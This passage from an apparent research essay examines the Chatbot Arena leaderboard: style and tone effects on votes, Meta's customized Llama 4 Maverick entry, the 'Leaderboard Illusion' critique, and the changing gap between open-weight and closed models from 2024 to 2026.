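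These effects look larger than the small difference in tone that LMSYS found between Llama 3's wins and losses, but the two are not directly comparable. The 64% covers many models, and if the stronger ones also tend to write more cheerfully, part of that figure reflects their strength. The recalculated ranking accounts for this by estimating the effects of tone and model strength together, and positive tone still helped. Claude 3.7 rose in that ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell.

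That version of Maverick had already caused an argument. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it promoted a high Arena rank for the model, but the version in the Arena was not the one people could download. In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

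The downloadable version did much worse. Meta's highest-ranked Llama 4 model was 50th in Cherry AI's copy from late June. It rose to 41st with style control, so length and formatting had not lifted its rank the way style and tone had lifted the experimental version's. The episode shows that a developer could deliberately produce a version that voters liked far more than the model it was releasing, but not that Meta had tuned Llama 3 70B for the Arena a year earlier.

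### Is style a distortion?

People who see style as a distortion complain that many readers use the ranking to choose a model for work that needs correct answers, where extra length or a friendly opening doesn't help. Willison had grown suspicious of the Arena partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, ranked only 20th. Arena has moved some way towards this view. By October 2026 the style-controlled ranking was its default, according to LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results.

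The opposing view is that voters are responding to real differences in quality. When LMSYS introduced style control, it wrote that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Someone who asks for a funny birthday poem wants it to be funny, and a clear layout makes a long explanation easier to use. Refusing to tell a harmless joke is also a failure, whatever the reason.

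Whether length improves a response depends on the prompt, but style control estimates one coefficient for length across every prompt in a category. It therefore discounts a long story and a padded proof in the same way. Llama 3's best results came from creative writing, so this adjustment may lower its score more than is warranted.

A more basic problem is that all these studies are observational, using votes on whatever answers the models happened to write. LMSYS gives the example of a model that reasons step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be correct. The regression may then attribute to length some votes that were due to the reasoning. Arena makes the same point about positive tone and quality. A randomised test could separate the effects of style and content, for instance by showing voters the same content in a plain version and a cheerful one. LMSYS said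 in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but the sentiment analysis a year later still relied on ordinary votes.

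## Did the result show that open models were catching up?

Open-weight models were catching up in the spring of 2024, but Llama 3 70B contributed only a small part of that progress, as measured by Arena scores. OpenAI widened the gap again within a month. Llama 3 stood out more for its licence and for how much Meta had improved on Llama 2.

### The reaction in April and May 2024

Four days after the release, Willison wrote that Llama 3 looked like the best openly licensed model so far. Willison ran a compressed 37 GB copy of the 70B version on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, after closing most other programs, and described the model as "starting to get competitive with GPT-4". Some less careful commentators declared within days that open models had closed the gap. On Hacker News, the user modeless wrote that the 400-billion-parameter model Meta was still training was "practically guaranteed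 to dominate".

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was more reserved. In *Llama 3*, a post from release day, Lambert called the new models "clear incremental steps up" for open models and judged the 70B's benchmark results comparable to the middle tier of closed ones. Lambert saw no sign that Meta trained more efficiently than its rivals. It had more compute, which closed developers could buy too. Lambert guessed that if Llama 3 had cost $100 million to train, Llama 4 might cost close to a billion, and concluded that open models were probably as healthy as they would ever be.

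Some users instead began to doubt the Arena. One, futureshock, argued on Hacker News that a model could win votes just by sounding more personal and confident. Another, tibbar, suspected that most questions were too easy to separate the best models from the rest. A third, zone411, warned that voters would reward wrong answers that sounded smart, but added that Llama 3 was also exceptionally strong for its size on every other benchmark so far.

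Ericsson replied on 23 April that the doubts were unfounded and that the Arena remained "a solid proxy for human judgement". In the same post, Ericsson called it "a populist metric" and thought a developer could probably gain a few points by tuning a model's style. These views are compatible because the Arena can measure visitors' preferences quite well even if those preferences are a poor guide to which model reasons best.

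Lambert (2024) reported in *ChatBotArena* that by 8 May many people were accusing Llama of "style doping". Lambert found the complaint funny because Meta's business is to keep people engaged with its apps, so a vote on which chatbot people like is close to what Meta needs to know. A company selling AI to other businesses has much less reason to care about that vote. Lambert also thought the Arena's many one-question conversations favoured open models, because developers without private data had little material for training on longer exchanges. This probably applies less to Meta, which according to Lambert had bought more preference data for Llama 2 alone than the Arena had collected in total.

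### The gap before and after Llama 3

The simplest test of whether open models were catching up is the difference in Arena score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. The December 2023 scores come from an update LMSYS posted that month, and the later scores come from the leaderboard copies already described.

| Date | Best closed model | Open-weight model | Gap | Predicted win rate of the open-weight model (ties as half) |
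| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, 1217 | Tulu 2 70B, 1105 | 112 | 34% |
| 20 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 1259 | Command R+, 1193 | 66 | 41% |
| 20 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 1259 | Llama 3 70B, 1198 | 61 | 41% |
| 26 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 1257 | Llama 3 70B, 1207 | 50 | 43% |
| 15 May 2024 | GPT-4o, 1289 | Llama 3 70B, 1203 | 86 | 38% |

Command R+ had already narrowed the gap from 112 points to 66 when Llama 3 arrived. Llama 3 narrowed it by another 5 points on its first leaderboard, well within the margin of error, and that reduction grew to about 15 points once the model had more votes. Roughly three quarters of the narrowing between December and late April therefore came before Llama 3. In December, when the best open-weight models were only close to GPT-3.5, LMSYS had already announced that the gap was narrowing.

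The last row is evidence against the view that open models had nearly caught up. After GPT-4o was added, the gap between the top open-weight and closed models was 20 points wider than just before Llama 3. This gap shrinks when a new open-weight leader comes out and grows when a new closed one does. The Arena's visitors and their questions also changed between December and April, so a difference of a few points means little.

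### What was new about Llama 3

Researchers could study Command R+, but its Creative Commons licence ruled out commercial use, as Willison noted when the model reached sixth place on 9 April. Nearly any company could build a product on Llama 3, which was a bigger change for businesses than a lead of 5 or 15 points.

Meta had also improved its own models a great deal. Scores from different boards are not directly comparable, but the December and April boards both include the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so Meta's models can be compared against it. Llama 2 70B was 84 points below it in December, and Llama 3 70B was 33 points above it on 20 April, a gain of about 117 points between models released nine months apart.

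It was cheap to use as well. According to Willison, on 22 April Fireworks AI charged $0.90 per million tokens (roughly 730,000 English words) for the 70B model, and Perplexity and Anyscale charged $1.00. None of these companies had trained the model, but anyone can host open weights, so hosts have to compete on price. Lambert expected this to "substantially kneecap" the growth of companies selling access to closed models.

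### Results on other tests

Epoch AI's benchmark index ranked Llama 3 70B fifth of the 50 models it tracked at the time of release, the same place as in the Arena. The table shows the index and three of the tests listed with it.

| Test | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's index | 106 | 121 | 126 | 126 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 60% | 79% | 81% | 85% |
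| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 26% | 41% | 47% | 47% |
| Hard mathematics (MATH Level 5) | 3% | 23% | 47% | 37% |

On the index, Meta closed three quarters of the gap to the leaders in one generation, so voters' taste does not explain the improvement. But the improvement was uneven: Llama 3 almost matched GPT-4 Turbo on general knowledge but solved half as many of the hard mathematics problems, which is consistent with its fall on the Arena's harder prompts.

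Another measure of the gap is how much earlier a closed model had reached the same level. In the Arena, the first closed model to outscore Llama 3 was the GPT-4 Turbo preview of November 2023, released about five months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 was already ahead, with a score of 126.0, so the lag was 13 months. Open-weight models therefore looked considerably closer to the frontier in the Arena than on the benchmarks. The size of that difference depends on a small margin, though, because Llama 3 beat the original GPT-4 in the Arena by only 9 points. If it had scored 10 points lower, its Arena lag would also have been 13 months.

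### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

A year later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the Arena had favoured a few large companies. The paper drew on data from 2 million battles and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere had entered several models in the Arena, including Command R+. The paper discloses this and explains that the study grew out of its authors' experience of submitting models.

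"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes the Arena for letting some developers test many unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 such versions in the main Arena in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March.

Picking the highest score among several versions of a model inflates the result, even if the versions are identical. Each measured score is the model's true strength plus some luck, and the highest score tends to come from a version that was lucky. If the standard error of a score is σ points, the highest score is expected to exceed the true strength by about 0.6σ with 2 identical versions, 1.5σ with 10 and 2.2σ with 50. After 3,000 votes, a third of them ties, σ is about 5 points, so the best of 50 would be expected to score around 12 points too high.

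LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives almost the same estimate, about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that the effect fades as new votes come in. The much larger gains in the paper come from a simulation. LMArena reasonably objects that the simulated result depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

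The researchers also tested this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere vision model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable, as LMArena pointed out. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a slightly bigger difference than chance would usually produce, and nine other models ranked between them.

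The second experiment is more worrying. LMArena replied that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. This is true if "better" means that Arena visitors like the model more. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick was better in that sense, but it was not the model people could download.

Singh and colleagues also found that closed models received more of the Arena's data. A developer that serves a model through its own interface can collect all the prompts visitors send to the model and train on them. The researchers estimated that closed models took part in 61.4% of battles and OpenAI's alone in 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7%. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9%. The paper's own total for open models is close to that, at 38.6%, when its separate 8.9% for fully open-source models is included.

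*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested whether training on Arena conversations helps by varying their share of a model's training data. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard does not use human votes, so the result does not show that the model would gain as much in the Arena itself.

If these findings are right, the Arena may have exaggerated the lead of closed models over most open-weight ones. Meta is the exception because it released open weights but did more private testing than any other company in the study.

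Neither document shows that Meta tested Llama 3 this way. The record of private versions covers only January to March 2025, and Singh and colleagues describe their evidence of earlier testing as anecdotal. The rules would have allowed it, because LMArena dates its published policy on unreleased models to 1 March 2024, seven weeks before Llama 3's release. OpenAI apparently tested an unreleased model soon afterwards. Lambert recounts that a "gpt2-chatbot" appeared in the Arena without a named maker, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then began tweeting about it.

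The vote counts are weak evidence that Llama 3's published score did not rest on earlier testing. The model had 2,754 votes two days after release, or about 1,400 a day, and LMSYS counted 12,719 battles in the week from 24 April, or about 1,800 a day. Ordinary voting after the release could therefore have produced the first score. The counts do not rule out private tests of versions that Meta never published.

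### The gap since 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the larger model that people had been waiting for, in July 2024. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 71 days behind the best closed models. Raschka measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and the day the open model's weights came out.

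The lag did not keep shrinking after that. It was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

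Other estimates for 2026 are mostly longer:

- Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its index since January 2026. An earlier version of the same analysis, also by Epoch AI, had it at three.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies a similar index to cybersecurity alone.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and gets four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones.

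The last of these suggests that some of the apparent catching up comes from training on public tests or very similar material. All of these figures also leave out models that the companies have not released.

Even so, the four-month gap on Epoch's index is much smaller than the 13 months by which Llama 3 trailed in April 2024. Open-weight models have come closer since then, but not steadily. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap on record, almost ten months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The 17-benchmark analysis finds the smallest gap one month later, at the release of DeepSeek-R1. Someone judging by a single release that winter could have concluded either that open models were catching up or that they were falling behind.

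The gap between open-weight and closed models has also narrowed and widened on the Arena. According to Tunguz (2026), the best models of each kind had nearly equal scores for almost a year after DeepSeek-R1, until new closed models pulled ahead in 2026. At the start of August the gap was 24 points, with Claude Fable 5 at 1509 and Kimi K3 at 1485, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the last week of November it was 39 points, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 and Kimi K3 at 1488, according to the site's weekly rankings digest, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Outside the top ten, the digest covers only Chinese models, so it could be missing a stronger open-weight model from elsewhere.

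Kimi K3's gap of 39 points is smaller than Llama 3's 50 or 61, but it ranks 22nd, whereas Llama 3 was joint fifth. Its rank is lower because there are now far more strong closed models just below the top, and models can no longer share a rank. The scores suggest that open-weight models have improved their position slightly, although the ranks alone would suggest that they had fallen far behind.

Even the scores are only roughly comparable. Arena now adjusts them for style by default, and since May 2026 it has included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that these bring in longer and harder prompts and produce no ties. Arena votes also separate the top models less clearly than the benchmarks do. Claude Fable 5.2 clearly leads Raschka's index, but the previous week's Arena figures from IT之家 put it only 15 points above Kimi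 K3, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of 52%.

Some of what made Llama 3 attractive no longer holds for the best open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Llama 3 70B, and compressed in the same way it would need about 1,400 GB of memory, far more than any laptop has. The price advantage also varies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight model three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, while the November digest lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon. Meta no longer opens all its leading models, and it released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own interface.
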